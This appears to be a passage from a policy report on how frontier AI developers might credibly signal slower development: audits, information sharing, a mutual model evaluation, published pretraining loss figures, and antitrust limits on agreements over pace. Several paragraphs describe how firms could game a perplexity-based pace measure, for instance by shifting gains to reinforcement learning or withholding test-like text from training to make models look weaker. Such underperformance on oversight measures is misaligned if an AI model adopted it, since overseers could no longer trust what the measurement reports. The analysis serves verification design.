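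By Kydd's standard, a signature reveals almost nothing, because a hardliner could sign without slowing down. Zuckerberg had rejected a coordinated slowdown, and Huang had urged companies to run as fast as they could, yet both took part. The promise of outside audits could become more useful. If every signatory admitted auditors with the access that METR has at Anthropic, the companies could begin to check each other's claims. A company that signed and then refused auditors would also look worse than if it had never signed. This depends on how the companies interpret "independent", since an auditor that checks only paperwork would learn nothing about how fast a company is moving.

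### Sharing data directly

Companies can also share information directly with each other. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to work on the safety of advanced models, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members, which did not include xAI, had signed an agreement to share information about flaws in their models, threats to them, and capabilities that could endanger the public, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

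Such sharing helps each company avoid accidents and gets staff at rival firms used to working together. But the agreement does not cover training schedules or plans, so a company can fully comply with it while racing. Even hardliners would want to know about flaws and threats.

In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models, and published the results in August. Each gave the other access with some safeguards relaxed. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70 percent of the questions in one factual test, while its own reasoning models answered more often but made more mistakes. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely than Claude to help with simulated misuse. This was a riskier form of cooperation than signing a declaration, because each company let its main rival look for embarrassing faults.

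The exercise also survived a commercial dispute. Shortly before the results came out, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude for breaching its terms of service, but said it would still allow access for safety testing. However, the exercise covered models that anyone could already use, so neither company learned from it what the other was training.

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI released something closer to a measure of pace. *Perplexity and Intelligence* records the pretraining loss of its base models, which shows how well they predict text they have not seen. At each step, a model assigns probabilities to the tokens (words or fragments of words) that might come next. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that typically gives the right token a probability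 of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. A better model might have a perplexity of 2.

METR used these data to calculate that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Competitors learned that OpenAI had been speeding up, which would not reassure them. But they also gained a baseline for checking any later claim by OpenAI that it had slowed down, as long as it kept publishing the figures. Sharing such data also carries a risk, because in some of the models of secrecy, knowing who is ahead makes a race worse.

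Anthropic published its own figures 12 days later, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Jared Kaplan warned that companies could game the measure. He also argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, and that limits based on it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error after pre-training.

That last objection is especially important for mutual restraint. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic agreed that neither would go below a certain perplexity. Both could comply while using reinforcement learning to make their models much more capable. Seeing these gains, each might suspect the other of cheating, so a bad measure could create distrust between firms that were both keeping their word. A company could also make its models look weaker by leaving text similar to the test out of their training data.

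The choice of text also matters. OpenAI measured its models on its own code, which its competitors presumably can't use, so two companies' figures are hard to compare unless they agree on a common test. An embedded evaluator could run that test at each company without showing any of them the text. The evaluator could also record how much computing power went into reinforcement learning, which would close the most obvious loophole.

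In Kydd's terms, publishing loss figures looks like a first round with very small stakes. OpenAI disclosed something and Anthropic reciprocated. Investors like to see evidence of rapid progress, so a hardliner could have done the same. The exchange therefore should not have made either company much more trusting of the other, but it could still lead to larger steps if it leads them to agree on a measure.

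### The antitrust obstacle

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. When rival companies agree to produce less or to delay better products, customers lose the benefits of competition. Courts often condemn such agreements without asking whether they were reasonable. An agreement to limit how fast AI improves could look very much like an agreement to delay better products.

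Good intentions may not be a defence under antitrust law. In 1978 a society of engineers told the US Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding because price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The court rejected this argument, saying that the law does not allow competitors to decide that competition itself is dangerous. Antitrust suits can also target agreements that don't concern prices. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American car makers for conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment, and they settled the case that year.

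Antitrust law distinguishes agreements between companies from decisions that a company makes alone. Anthropic can delay its next model, admit evaluators and publish its loss figures on its own. Joint work on safety is often lawful too. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that sharing information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns if the sharing was properly designed. That statement should apply to much of what the Frontier Model Forum does.

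Conditional pledges are harder to classify under antitrust law. "We will slow down if you do" is an offer to a competitor, even if a company makes it in public. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission acted against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, because its chief executive had used a call with analysts to explain how the company would end a price war if its rival cooperated. A conditional pledge may therefore do the most to reassure an AI firm's rivals but also be among the statements with the greatest legal risk.

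On 18 September 2026, six days after the leaders' declarations, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported. This is difficult to prove, because companies can say similar things, or even act in similar ways, without having agreed on anything. The models released that autumn also make it hard to argue that the companies carried out an agreement to slow down. But even a lawsuit that fails may lead companies' lawyers to advise executives to stop talking to each other.

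Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver that would let companies discuss safety, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the costly signals and all the outside verification described here are already legal, so companies can use them without a waiver. A common limit on the pace of development would probably be illegal without one.

Critics such as Sacks, who accused the companies of wanting to form a cartel, regard the request for an exemption as a ruse. The request can't show whether they are right, because companies would ask for an exemption whether they wanted to restrict competition or avoid a catastrophe. A company's actions without an exemption are better evidence. Anthropic put off its next training run by six weeks, which made the charge against it less plausible, though a delay that short does not refute it.

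The exemption could also do harm. Companies that met to discuss pace might discuss prices too, or set safety standards that new competitors could not afford to meet. In November the US Chamber of Commerce published the views of antitrust experts in *AI & Antitrust*. Most of those who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could make companies more confident about exchanging safety findings and evaluators' reports. It would help less with an agreement on pace, because it does not stop private plaintiffs, such as the chatbot subscribers, from suing.
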